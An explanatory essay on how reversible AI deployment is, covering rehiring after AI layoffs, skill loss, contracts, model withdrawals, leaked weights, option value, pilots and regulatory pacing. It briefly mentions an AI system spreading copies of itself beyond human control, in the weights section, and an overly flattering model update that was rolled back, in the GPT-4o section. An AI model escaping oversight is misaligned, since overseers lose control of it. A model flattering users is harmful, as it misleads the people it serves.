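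The narrower reading seems more plausible. TechSpot reports that the research firm Gartner surveyed 321 customer-service leaders in October 2025 and found that only 20% had reduced headcount while moving to AI. If that is at all typical, 32% of all managers can't have cut roles for AI and then restored them. The comparison is rough, because Gartner covered one field and a manager can cut a role without reducing total headcount.

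Even then, the 32% counts managers rather than jobs, so a manager who cut 200 posts and restored one counts as much as one who restored them all. Managers also restored some roles for reasons that had little to do with any fault in the AI. UA.News' *19.1% of US workers asked to return after AI replacement* reports that, among managers who had rehired, 40% cited knowledge that the technology couldn't replace and 39% cited growing business demand. Robert Half, which makes its money from hiring, found a similar mix of reasons in a Canadian survey of 1,365 hiring managers. Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course* reports that 34% of those who had eliminated positions restored them, and 38% gave higher demand as a reason.

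SHL, which sells tools for assessing job candidates, surveyed 1,029 employed adults in the United States and 1,007 in Britain online in June and July 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026). In the American sample, 19% said their employer had laid them off or replaced them because of AI and later asked them back, as did 13% of the British sample. These are shares of all the workers surveyed, although the headline of People Matters' *Nearly 1 in 5 workers laid off due to AI are asked* makes the American figure sound like a share of those laid off.

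Taken literally, the American result is hard to believe. About 160 million Americans have jobs, so 19% would be about 30 million people. By October 2026, employers had attributed 121,401 of that year's announced job cuts to AI, according to a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas that UA.News cites. Announcements miss many layoffs, but surely not enough to explain the gap. Either the sample was unusual or many respondents understood "replaced by AI" loosely. The survey also left out people who were still unemployed, and an invitation to return isn't a completed rehire.

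The best data come from staff records. Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) reports that Visier, a workforce software company, examined records covering 2.4 million employees at 142 companies and found that about 5.3% of laid-off staff returned to their former employer. That figure includes layoffs for every reason and excludes restored jobs filled by new people. To measure reversal properly, a researcher would have to follow a fixed group of firms from the day they made cuts and record which jobs came back, how soon, and who filled them.

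The SHL survey is more useful for estimating what reversal costs. Of the workers whom employers had asked back, 51% wanted a substantial pay rise and 42% wanted written guarantees of job security. Suppose the insurer rehires 100 adjusters who used to earn $100,000 each and pays them 20% more. The rise costs $2 million a year, which the claims system saves in a month. The main obstacle is therefore probably finding enough competent people in time, rather than paying them.

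### How skills fade

People can lose a skill while still employed to use it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator, including watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over demands more skill than usual because something has gone wrong. But people lose skills they don't practise, and an operator who has only been watching has little recent feel for how the plant behaves.

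Bainbridge saw that early automated plants worked partly because their operators had once controlled them by hand, experience the next generation wouldn't have. She concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators so rarely intervene. Her remedies included simulator practice and a short period of manual control in each shift. At the insurer, adjusters would decide some claims from start to finish every week, including ordinary ones the system could handle.

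In her paper, she argued from existing research and didn't measure how fast skills decline. Budzyń and colleagues tried to measure this in a 2025 study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, published in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology. The doctors performed colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After the centres introduced an AI system that highlights suspicious areas, the doctors used it in some examinations but not others.

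The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth.

This result is worrying, but the study can't establish that AI caused it, because there was no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Critics pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Something else may have changed too, because even the examinations with AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than the doctors had found unaided before. The study also can't show whether the doctors had lost skill or were just less attentive without the usual prompts. A lost skill would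 take longer to recover than attention, which might return within days.

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models how a loss of skill could become permanent. Adaptive capacity, *z*, is the ability to handle unfamiliar problems, on a scale from 0 to 1. People maintain it through exploration, *s*, which includes diagnosing problems, testing alternatives and correcting mistakes. AI assistance, *a*, replaces some of that exploration:

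s = s₀ − α × a

Here s₀ is the amount of exploration without AI, and α is how strongly AI replaces it. Capacity then changes over time at this rate:

change in z = η × s × z^γ × (1 − z) − ρ × (1 − s) × z

Capacity grows with practice at a rate set by η and erodes without it at a rate set by ρ. Battu assumes γ is greater than 1, which makes a skill harder to rebuild once little of it is left, for instance because the people who could teach it have gone.

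With Battu's example values (s₀ = 0.85, α = 0.6, η = 4, ρ = 1 and γ = 2), the two effects balance at these levels:

| AI assistance | Capacity that a skilled team settles at | Minimum capacity needed to avoid collapse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 5% |
| 30% | 86% | 14% |
| 50% | 71% | 29% |
| 58.3% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 0% | Collapse from any level |

The decline is gentle at first and then sudden, and it is hard to reverse by using less AI. If a team's capacity has fallen to 25% under 70% assistance, cutting assistance to 50% won't stop the decline, because the team would need a capacity of at least 29% to recover at that level. Cutting assistance to 30% would let it recover. If capacity falls below 5%, even removing the AI isn't enough, and the firm has to retrain people or hire new ones.

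In this model, private firms use more AI assistance than is best for society, because some of the benefits of a capable worker go to colleagues, future employers and the public. Battu's illustration gives future capacity a weight of 0.58 for society and 0.035 for the private user. With those weights, the equations give an optimal level of AI assistance of a little under half the maximum for society and the full maximum for the private user.

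That conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that private users undervalue capacity, and Battu chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism rather than to fit any data. If γ were less than 1, a team would recover smoothly and there would be no collapse. AI can also increase exploration in the model, if α is negative. An insurer could aim for that by having adjusters write down their own assessment before seeing the system's answer.

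### Contracts and computing commitments

A firm may have to keep paying for a system after it stops using it. If the insurer commits to $500,000 a month for three years and withdraws the system after one year, it still owes $12 million. The finance director can give notice, but only the vendor can waive the remaining payments. The insurer may also need to buy a new licence for the old claims software.

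The vendor's terms may also worsen once the insurer has lost its alternatives. TechSpot reports that rising costs have led some providers of AI tools to tighten their usage limits. The contract should therefore state what the vendor must hand over when the contract ends, including the records of past decisions, and in what format.

Companies that build AI models face a larger version of this problem, because they can stop a training run in minutes but must still pay for their chips and data centres.

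### Users who depend on the system

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, until then the default model, from ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the old model, and others described its removal as the loss of a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on had been a mistake.

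OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o without technical difficulty, and that April it had rolled back an overly flattering update to the model within days. But it had underestimated how attached users were to the model. People who rely on a model for work need time to test a replacement before the old one is withdrawn, while those who regard it as a companion may not accept a replacement at all.

OpenAI succeeded on its second attempt to retire GPT-4o, which it announced in late January 2026 and completed in ChatGPT on 13 February. By OpenAI's own figures, only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though with hundreds of millions of users that was still hundreds of thousands of people, and users on the free plan couldn't choose it. Some people protested again, but most users had moved to newer models in the six months between the two attempts, so running the old and new versions side by side probably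 made the withdrawal easier.

An insurer's customers will get used to an automated claims system that pays them within minutes. Before expanding the system, the insurer can estimate how many people it would hurt by withdrawing the system at a week's notice, and which of them would have no alternative.

### Copies outside the firm's control

A developer can't recall published model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. In early 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about two weeks somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. Meta could still publish improved versions, but it couldn't make people replace their copies or stop them from removing safeguards. An AI system that spread copies of itself beyond human control would be an extreme version of the same problem.

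Publishing a model's weights can still make changes easier for its users to reverse. An insurer with its own copy of a model can return to it even if the developer goes out of business, as long as the insurer has the computers and staff to run it. The GPT-4o users did not have this option because OpenAI never released that model's weights.

The insurer's decisions can also affect records outside the firm. If its system wrongly flags a driver as a suspected fraudster and sends the flag to a database that other insurers consult, correcting the insurer's own file doesn't correct the database or the other insurers' records. The insurer needs a list of everyone who receives its data and a contractual right to have errors corrected. It can test this by sending out a correction and checking a month later who has applied it.

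## Comparing full deployment, a pilot and waiting

Suppose an insurer finds that returning to human adjusters after automating its claims would take eight months. It can deploy the claims system everywhere, try it on a small share of claims first, or wait a year. To compare these options, economists add option value to the usual sum of expected gains and losses. The idea comes partly from conservation economics, where the concern was losing wild land that nobody could restore.

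### Where option value comes from

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and an article by the economist Claude Henry from the same year showed that the chance to learn more is a reason to hold off on a permanent change. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) presents this argument as a two-period model. In the first period, a planner can either permanently develop a piece of land or leave it wild. Nobody yet knows what the land will be worth in the second period, whether developed or wild, but research will reveal this before that period begins.

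Suppose developed land will be worth 60 in the second period, while wild land is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing. Wild land is worth 50 on average, so a planner who compares averages develops the land and expects 60. A planner who leaves the land alone until the research is finished can keep it wild if it turns out to be worth 100 and develop it otherwise, and so expects (100 + 60)/2 = 80. The extra 20 is the option value, which can't be negative because the planner can always ignore the research.

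Option value can matter even when development looks far better. Fisher and Hanemann give a partly hypothetical example about land that is home to a wild relative of corn that might help breeders. They put the expected future benefits of development at $3.1 billion and those of preservation at less than $0.8 billion. The option value is still $328 million, so the planner should develop now only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than that amount.

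Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, gave the standard treatment of when firms should invest. A company can build a factory today or wait until next year, when it will know the price of what the factory makes. If it builds today, it can no longer decide against building if the price falls. Dixit and Pindyck add the value of that lost option to the cost of building before applying the ordinary rule, which is to build if the expected returns exceed the cost. A project that is expected to make money may therefore still be worth postponing.

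### When waiting is worth something

Environmental economists call the value of waiting for more information "quasi-option value". OECD's chapter *Quasi-option value* gives three conditions for it: the outcome must be uncertain, the decision must be at least partly irreversible, and the decision-maker must be able to learn something before making it.

The second condition is why a good fallback makes delay less valuable. If an insurer could undo a deployment completely and at no cost, it could try the system and stop if the results were bad. *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* makes the general point that when a firm can fully reverse an investment, uncertainty doesn't affect its timing.

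Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, stresses that the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns by waiting. The information also has to arrive while the decision is still open, and the delay must not do too much damage itself. People who argue for delay tend to forget this last condition, which the OECD chapter illustrates with climate policy. Waiting for better science avoids spending money that can't be recovered, but warming continues in the meantime, and that may be irreversible too.

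Fisher and Hanemann also assume that the planner learns just as much without developing the land. This assumption often fails for software. An insurer can wait for a rival's results or the vendor's next version, but some faults show up only in live claims. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* examines the extreme case, in which only an irreversible commitment produces the information, and shows, using the example of releasing genetically modified organisms, that the argument for holding back can then disappear. A pilot is an attempt to avoid this problem by learning from a commitment small enough to undo.

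Economists call Henry's result the *irreversibility effect*: someone who expects to know more later takes a less irreversible position today. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found strong support for it in a laboratory experiment. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that it holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. That exception probably matters little to a company that simply adds up expected profits.

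### A worked example

Suppose an insurer gives its claims system a 70% chance of success. Success is worth $100 million. Failure costs $150 million if the insurer has dismissed its adjusters and can't go back, but only $35 million if it has kept a fallback and can undo the deployment after a year. Keeping the fallback costs $5 million. All amounts are present values.

The insurer could also run a one-year pilot that costs 2. If the system is sound, delaying full deployment for the pilot also means losing 10 of the gains. At the end of the year the insurer knows whether the system works, and if it doesn't, the adjusters carry on as before.

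| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way back | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 | 25 |
| Deploy now, with a fallback | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 35 − 5 | 54.5 |
| Pilot for a year, then decide | 0.7 × (100 − 10) − 2 | 61 |
| Pilot, if the delay forgoes 20 | 0.7 × (100 − 20) − 2 | 54 |
| Pilot, if it catches only 60% of failures | 0.7 × 90 − 0.3 × 0.4 × 150 − 2 | 43 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then deploy with no way back | 0.7 × 90 − 0.3 × 150 | 18 |

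Deploying without a fallback has a positive expected value, so a finance director who approves any project that meets that test would approve it. In the table, only waiting without learning is worse. Most of the improvement comes from adding a fallback, which costs 5 and raises the expected value by 29.5. The pilot adds another 6.5.

The ranking of the pilot and the fallback could therefore easily change. Deploying with a fallback is better if the delay reduces the gains by more than about 19, or if the pilot catches fewer than about 86% of failures. A pilot can also lead the insurer to reject a sound system. If this happened to one sound system in ten, the insurer would lose 0.7 × 0.1 × 90 = 6.3, nearly all of the pilot's advantage.

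An insurer with an imperfect pilot could keep its fallback as well. Suppose it pays the 5 only if it goes on to deploy, which it does 82% of the time. With a pilot that catches 60% of failures, the plan is worth

0.7 × 90 − 0.12 × 35 − 0.82 × 5 − 2 = 52.7

This is much better than the 43 for the same pilot without a fallback, but slightly worse than skipping the pilot and deploying with a fallback straight away.

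The choice also depends on the 70% chance of success, which is somebody's judgement. If the chance is between about 84% and 96%, the insurer should deploy now and keep the fallback. Deploying without a fallback is best only above about 96%. A manager who wants to skip both the pilot and the fallback is therefore claiming to be very sure the system will succeed, and colleagues can ask for the evidence.

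The example also shows why writers disagree about how to measure option value. Suppose the insurer could learn the outcome for free by watching another company for a year. Waiting would then be worth 0.7 × 90 = 63. Fisher and Hanemann would subtract the 18 from waiting and learning nothing, which gives an option value of 45. The OECD chapter's method would instead subtract the value of the best choice available without learning. If the insurer can't have a fallback, that is the 25 from deploying now, and the option value is 38. The difference of 7 is the expected cost of a year's delay. Fisher argues that the environmental theory and Dixit and Pindyck's are formally equivalent, but the OECD chapter cites later work by the economist Christian Traeger which shows that they are distinct, though related. The 38 is more useful for a budget because it is the most the insurer should pay for a perfect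 test.

Calculating option value more carefully doesn't make up for poor estimates of the basic quantities. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation, but had much less effect than ordinary questions such as what the forests are worth to people elsewhere. The insurer's basic estimates could also be too low. The cost of failure would be more than 150 if that figure left out harm to claimants, and a year's delay would forgo more than 10 if rivals took the insurer's customers.

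### "Pilot Early, Commit Late"

The pilot in this example produces only a test result. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a pilot meant to make the firm better at using AI while the technology improves. The paper is a theoretical preprint from September 2026, and Tewari works at an investment firm that specialises in AI.

In the model, a firm's surplus in each of two periods is *A* × *k* × *m*. *A* is the economic importance of the task. *k* is the firm's capability, such as clean data, trained staff and good ways of checking results. *m* is the *frontier*, meaning how good and cheap the available AI is. Today's frontier is m₀, and the next period's frontier, M, is uncertain, with an average of μ.

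Full deployment has a cost *I* that the firm can't recover. The three choices are worth:

deploy = A × k₀ × m₀ − I + δ × A × (k₀ + d) × [m₀ + ρ × (μ − m₀)]

wait = δ × average of max(A × k₀ × M − I, 0)

pilot = −p + δ × average of max(A × (k₀ + ℓ) × M − I, 0)

A firm that deploys earns a surplus at once and gains capability *d* from running the system. But it has built its work around today's AI, so it captures only a share *ρ* of later progress. A firm that waits earns nothing now, then sees in the second period how good AI has become and deploys only if doing so is profitable. A firm that pilots does the same, except that it spends *p* now and enters the second period with extra capability *ℓ*. The factor *δ* discounts second-period sums to present value.

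Tewari illustrates the model with A = 1, k₀ = 0.8, m₀ = 1, I = 2, δ = 0.95, d = 0.2, ℓ = 0.4 and p = 0.12. If the firm waits, later deployment pays only if the frontier passes 2/0.8 = 2.5. A pilot raises the firm's capability to 1.2, which lowers that threshold to 2/1.2 = 1.67. With an expected frontier of 2.4 and Tewari's baseline uncertainty, the chance that later deployment pays is about 35% after waiting and 92% after a pilot. Waiting is worth 0.160 and the pilot 0.726.

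Little of that value comes from flexibility. If the frontier were certain to reach 2.4, the pilot would still be worth 0.95 × (1.2 × 2.4 − 2) − 0.12 = 0.716. The pilot's value here comes mainly from the skill it builds, and it is worthwhile only if that skill still applies after a change of model.

Some of what an insurer learns from a pilot would still be useful after the next model release. It might find out which records it can lawfully use, which claims need human judgement, how to tell a good decision from a bad one, and how adjusters behave once they have the tool. It can also test any vendor's model on a library of 2,000 old claims with agreed correct answers. Instructions tuned to the quirks of one model, or a polished demonstration for the board, would be of little use after the next release. In Tewari's terms, a pilot that produced only these would have an ℓ close to zero, however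 much activity it involved.

The most surprising result concerns faster progress. Better AI next year makes all three choices more valuable, but it may add less to deployment than to the others, because the firm that deploys now captures only part of the improvement. A small rise in the whole range of possible future frontiers favours the pilot over deployment when

(k₀ + ℓ) × chance that later deployment pays > ρ × (k₀ + d)

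The formulas also give the share of later progress that a deployed system would have to capture for immediate deployment to be the best choice:

| Expected frontier | Value of waiting | Value of a pilot | Share a deployed system must capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.000 | −0.103 | 66% |
| 1.8 | 0.014 | 0.117 | 48% |
| 2.4 | 0.160 | 0.726 | 73% |

A firm that becomes more optimistic about AI should sometimes put off full deployment as a result. For example, if a firm's system would capture 70% of later progress and the firm expects a frontier of 1.8, full deployment is worth 0.282, which is more than the pilot. If the firm instead expects a frontier of 2.4, full deployment is worth 0.681, but the pilot is worth even more.

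A firm can raise ρ by building its system so that it can replace one part without rebuilding the rest. For example, an insurer might keep its claims records, tests and payment rules separate from the vendor's model. This usually costs money or reduces speed, and Tewari's model leaves out both effects.

### What the model proves

Tewari proves several results that hold for any numbers that fit the assumptions, including the condition for faster progress to favour the pilot. Tewari also proves that a pilot beats waiting exactly when the expected value of the capability it builds exceeds its cost, and that greater uncertainty about the frontier, with the same average, never lowers the value of waiting or piloting and leaves the value of deployment unchanged. This is because a firm that waits or pilots can decline to deploy if AI disappoints, while a firm that has already deployed gets the bad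 outcomes as well as the good ones.

The proof that "pilot early, commit late" can be the best policy shows only that a pilot is the best choice if enough is learned from it. This follows from the model's assumptions, which set no upper limit on learning and hold the pilot's cost fixed as learning grows.

Tewari chose the inputs for the table to show different outcomes and doesn't present them as estimates for real firms. With these inputs, the required share falls and then rises again, but he doesn't claim that it always will. The table also mixes two effects. In its examples, a higher expected frontier comes with a wider range of outcomes, whereas in the theorem about faster progress, the whole range moves up without widening.

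For an insurer worried about wrongful refusals, the largest gap in Tewari's model is that AI never does any harm. At worst, a firm deploys a system that earns too little to cover its cost. The model's pilot also doesn't reveal whether the system works, though Tewari acknowledges that a real one might. A good pilot can reduce both the risk of buying too early and the risk of a damaging failure. His model is therefore a guide to the first risk, and the worked example above is a better guide to the second.

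### How firms misuse pilots

A trial preserves a choice only if the firm could stop afterwards. Tewari cites a 2004 article by the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal, who warn that a decision made in steps isn't automatically an option. The firm also needs a limit on its losses and a real decision at the end. Tewari argues from theory here and gives no cases of failed pilots, but the worked example shows how much the common errors could cost.

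The easiest way to get a good result from a pilot is to pick easy cases. An insurer might run its pilot on simple travel claims and then deploy the system for house fires. If the faults affect only the types of claims left out of the pilot, the pilot catches no failures, and its value falls from $61 million to $16 million. That is less than the $25 million from deploying without a pilot, because the pilot delays deployment by a year without revealing the faults.

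Even a fair sample can be too small. Suppose the system mishandles one kind of claim that makes up one in every 1,000. A pilot with 500 randomly chosen claims has a 61% chance of including none of them. With 3,000 claims the chance falls to 5%, though someone still has to notice the mistake. The insurer can take a random sample and add more claims of the kinds it finds hard. It should also have adjusters recheck the refusals. A one-year pilot can't reveal a harm that takes five years to develop, such as the loss of experienced staff, however many claims it includes.

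Managers can also decide what counts as success after they have seen the results. Suppose a faulty system has a 20% chance of looking good on any one measure. If the insurer chooses a single measure in advance, the pilot catches 80% of failures and is worth $52 million. If the insurer records five independent measures and then reports the best one, a faulty system passes 67% of the time and the pilot is worth about $31 million. This can happen even when managers are honest, because speed, cost, accuracy, complaints and staff satisfaction are all reasonable measures, and one of them will often look encouraging.

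Tewari recommends stating in advance which observable result leads to deployment and which leads to abandonment. Such a rule also keeps the insurer from extending the pilot indefinitely. Once the pilot has shown that the system works, a second year would cost another $12 million ($10 million in forgone gains and $2 million in running costs).

Sunk costs, which the firm has already paid and can't recover, distort the decision at the end of a pilot. Suppose the pilot gives mixed results and the chance of success is now 50%. Deploying with no way back would be worth 0.5 × 90 − 0.5 × 150 = −$30 million. The money spent on the pilot is gone whatever the insurer does, so the wish not to waste it is no reason to deploy. But if the pilot's integration work makes full deployment $3 million cheaper, that saving belongs in the calculation. The insurer should also consider deploying with a fallback,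 which would still be worth 0.5 × 90 − 0.5 × 35 − 5 = $22.5 million.

The last error is to give up the fallback before the results arrive. An insurer that expects good results may lay off its adjusters in the ninth month of a twelve-month pilot to book the savings in the current financial year. If the pilot then finds a serious fault, the insurer has nobody to process the claims. If the failure costs the full $150 million, the plan is worth 0.7 × 90 − 0.3 × 150 − 2 = $16 million, the same as a pilot that detects nothing. Signing a long vendor contract halfway through has a similar effect, because it makes stopping expensive just before the insurer learns whether it should stop. The layoffs and the contract should therefore both wait until someone has checked the results.

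## Setting a pace when harms fall on society

In the earlier comparison, deploying the claims system with no way to reverse it was worth $25 million to the insurer on average, despite a 30% chance of failure. Suppose a failure also costs outsiders $200 million, mostly through the debts and hardship of people whose valid claims the system refuses. The deployment's expected value to society is then $25 million − 0.3 × $200 million = −$35 million, but the insurer still expects a profit, so it goes ahead.

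With the same gains and losses as before, deployment pays the insurer if the chance of failure is below 40%, but it benefits society only if that chance is below about 22%. Between those figures, the insurer and the public would disagree about whether to deploy even if better information about the system led them to agree on the risk. The insurer's own possible loss might persuade it to run a pilot, but a firm with little to lose from failure wouldn't have that reason.

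### When each sector should adopt

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be dangerous. In their model, each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may have undiscovered harmful uses. If it does, they come to light at an unknown date, an event Acemoglu and Lensman call a disaster. From then on, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology is. Only some sectors can then switch back to the old technology.

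Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the danger exists. A planner who counts everyone's gains and losses should move a sector to the new technology when

N − O > μ × λ × η × [O/(r − g_O) + (d − 1) × N/(r − g_N)]

*N* and *O* are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, g_N and g_O are their growth rates, and *r* is the discount rate. The chance that the technology is dangerous is *μ*. If it is, *λ* is the yearly chance that the danger is discovered, and *η* is the chance that the sector then can't return to the old technology. Damage is *d* times the sector's output. The left side is this year's gain from switching, and the right side is the chance of getting stuck this year multiplied by the cost of being stuck.

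Suppose a sector would produce $100 million a year with the old technology and $120 million with the new one, a gain of $20 million. If there is a 20% chance that the new technology is dangerous, and a 5% chance each year that any danger is revealed, the chance of a disaster this year is 1%. If half the sectors can't return to the old technology, the chance that a disaster happens and the sector is stuck with the new one is 0.5%.

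A stuck sector loses the old technology's future output. If that output starts at $100 million a year and grows 2% annually, then at a 4% discount rate it is worth $100 million/(0.04 − 0.02) = $5 billion. If damage is twice the sector's output, the sector also does $120 million more harm than good in the first year. With 2.6% annual growth, that net harm costs $120 million/(0.04 − 0.026) = $8.6 billion. The two losses total $13.6 billion, so a 0.5% chance of getting stuck costs $68 million on average. This is far more than the $20 million gain, so the sector should wait.

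If calm years bring the chance of danger down to 5%, the expected cost falls to $17 million and the sector should switch. A sector where damage would be five times output should wait until the chance falls to about 2%, because at 5% its expected cost is still $49 million.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's own example, the two technologies start out equally good, and damage ranges from one to five times output across the sectors. They set the initial chance of danger at 20%, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser kinds of misuse. Their formula gives the following path if no disaster happens:

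| Year | Chance that the technology is dangerous | Sectors using it, if it improves by 2.6% a year | Sectors using it, if it improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption accelerates because each halving of the estimated danger roughly doubles the excess damage that a sector can risk. The long initial delay comes partly from assuming that the new technology starts with no advantage. If it started 20% better and then improved by 2.6% a year, the first sectors would adopt it after about three years instead of 18, but the last would still wait about 35 years.

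Gradual adoption also depends on differences between sectors. In the model, each sector switches completely on its own date, and equally dangerous sectors would all switch on the same date. The result therefore supports automating simple travel claims years before disability claims, but not moving either of them over slowly. Gradual adoption also requires some risk that a sector will be unable to return to the old technology. If every sector could switch back immediately, each should adopt the new technology as soon as it produced more than the old.

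### Faster progress can call for slower adoption

In the table, the faster-improving technology spreads further at first. By year 30 it has fallen behind, and it reaches the last sectors about 16 years after the slower-improving one.

Faster progress makes the new technology more useful, but it also makes the damage grow faster if a sector gets stuck. In the example with damage at twice output and a 5% chance of danger, raising the growth rate from 2.6% to 3.8% increases the expected cost from $17 million to $81 million. The planner should then wait, even though this year's gain is the same. A short delay also then loses relatively little, because most of the technology's benefits lie far in the future.

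This result requires damage to be at least as large as the output of every sector and to grow with the technology's capability. Even then, it holds only after some time, because the technology's growing advantage can matter more early on. If damage is smaller than output, faster progress raises the best rate of adoption. When the size of the damage is uncertain, any chance of large damage is a reason to wait longer, even if the average damage is small.

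The size of the effect depends on the less plausible assumption that stuck sectors stay stuck forever. With 3.8% growth and a 4% discount rate, half the present value of the damage comes more than 340 years after the disaster. If stuck sectors could escape after 30 years, the expected cost in the example would be $6.5 million with slower progress and $7.2 million with faster progress. Both are well below the $20 million gain, so the planner would adopt either way. Before citing fast progress as a reason for delay, a regulator should therefore ask how long it would take to undo a deployment.

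### Why one tax for every sector may fail

Firms follow the same rule as the planner but count only the damage they bear themselves, so they adopt too early. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with firms that count the square root of the damage multiple, so they treat a multiple of four as two. The last sectors then adopt after about 30 years instead of 43 with the slower technology, and after about 40 instead of 59 with the faster one.

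A tax on using the technology can correct this if the government sets it separately for each sector. The tax should equal the part of the expected damage that the firm ignores. Unlike the tax on automated jobs, which corrects for lost demand, this one depends on the chance of a disaster, so it tends to fall as years pass without one and rise as the technology grows more capable. In the long run it falls to zero only if the yearly chance of discovering a danger exceeds the technology's growth rate.

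A uniform tax across sectors can delay adoption, but it can't change which sector adopts first. For example, suppose a hospital supplier and a social media platform would each gain $20 million a year from the technology, with a 5% chance of danger. Damage in the hospital sector would be twice output, and lawsuits would make the supplier pay for all of it. Damage on social media would be five times output, but the platform would pay for only a fifth of it.

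| | Expected cost to the firm | Expected cost to society | Best for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital supplier | $17 million | $17 million | Adopt |
| Social media platform | $6 million | $49 million | Wait |

A single tax would have to be about $14 million a year to make the platform wait, but anything above about $3 million also stops the hospital supplier. A single tax can work only if firms themselves bear more damage in the sectors that are more dangerous to society.

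Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a regulatory sandbox for cases where this condition fails. Sectors that could do less than a chosen level of damage may use the technology freely, while the rest must wait until a set date. They prove that some sandbox always improves on leaving firms alone if every firm bears less than the full damage and the sectors are otherwise alike. In the example, a sandbox would let the hospital supplier adopt the technology while the platform waits. The regulator still has to know roughly how much damage each sector could do.

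### If people learn about harms only through use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, evidence about the danger arrives at the same rate regardless of how many sectors use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and doubts that it applies to many of the harms people worry about. Nobody can fully test in a laboratory how AI changes students' motivation or the job market. If people learn about such harms only by using the technology, they learn nothing about them during a pause.

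His model has two periods, which can stand for two years. Suppose that full use of a technology brings society 10 a year, but that a harmful technology also does damage of 40 a year. The chance of discovering the harm in the first year equals the share of the economy that uses the technology. With both years counting equally, his assumptions give these levels of use for the first year:

| Chance that the technology is harmful | No way to learn | Learning only by use, reversible | Learning only by use, irreversible | Tests find half of all dangers without use, irreversible |
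|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 0% |
| 28% | 0% | 100% | 43% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If a technology has a 28% chance of causing harm and society has no way to learn whether it will, society should avoid it, because its average value is 10 − 0.28 × 40 = −1.2 a year. But if society can reverse the deployment, it should accept that average loss for a year to find out whether the technology is safe. There is a 72% chance that it is, in which case it brings 10 in the second year, so the plan is worth −1.2 + 0.72 × 10 = 6 on average.

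When a deployment can't be reversed and regulators learn about its danger through use, an optimistic regulator who would otherwise have allowed full use restricts it somewhat, while a pessimistic one who would otherwise have allowed none permits some in order to learn. If tests can find the danger without use, irreversibility favours waiting.

Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises Gans's view that the case for a pause rests on learning about harms during it. Anyone who proposes a delay should therefore be able to say which tests they will run and what result would end the delay.

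Gans's model probably exaggerates how much use is needed to reveal a harm, though. It gives use by 1% of the economy only a 1% chance of revealing the harm, whereas a random sample of a few days' claims would probably include even a rare kind that the insurer's system mishandles. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) offers practical advice closer to this sampling approach, recommending small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage, instead of a pause. Small experiments work less well for harms that arise from everybody using a technology at once, such as a general loss of trust in what people see online.

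Gans also considers ways to make a bad result easier to handle. A government that has already paid for stronger cyber security or support for displaced workers has less need to rush adoption in order to learn about the harm. He favours funding several AI designs because, if the dominant one turns out to be harmful, there may otherwise be no developed alternative to switch to.

### A cap that rises with the evidence

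People usually learn both by doing and by waiting, and *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models the two together. Some side effects appear only after many people have used a product for several years, so neither a large launch alone nor a long wait alone would reveal them.

This changes the best pace in the two-year example. Suppose nobody can reverse the use of the technology with a 20% chance of being harmful. Half of all dangers come to light in the first year even if nobody uses the technology, and the other half come to light in proportion to how widely it is used. Society should then allow a third of full use in the first year, which is worth 5.3, compared with 5 for waiting and 4 for full use at once.

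A firm that bears only half the damage from automation would fully deploy it immediately. The regulator can instead cap deployment at a third for the first year. If no harm has appeared by the second year, the cap rises to 100%. Otherwise, it stays at a third.

Koh and Sanguanmoo call this an *adaptive speed limit*. In each period, the regulator uses the evidence it has to work out how far it would expand the technology if it were in charge, and makes that level the maximum. The firm may go more slowly, and it pays no tax as long as it stays within the limit.

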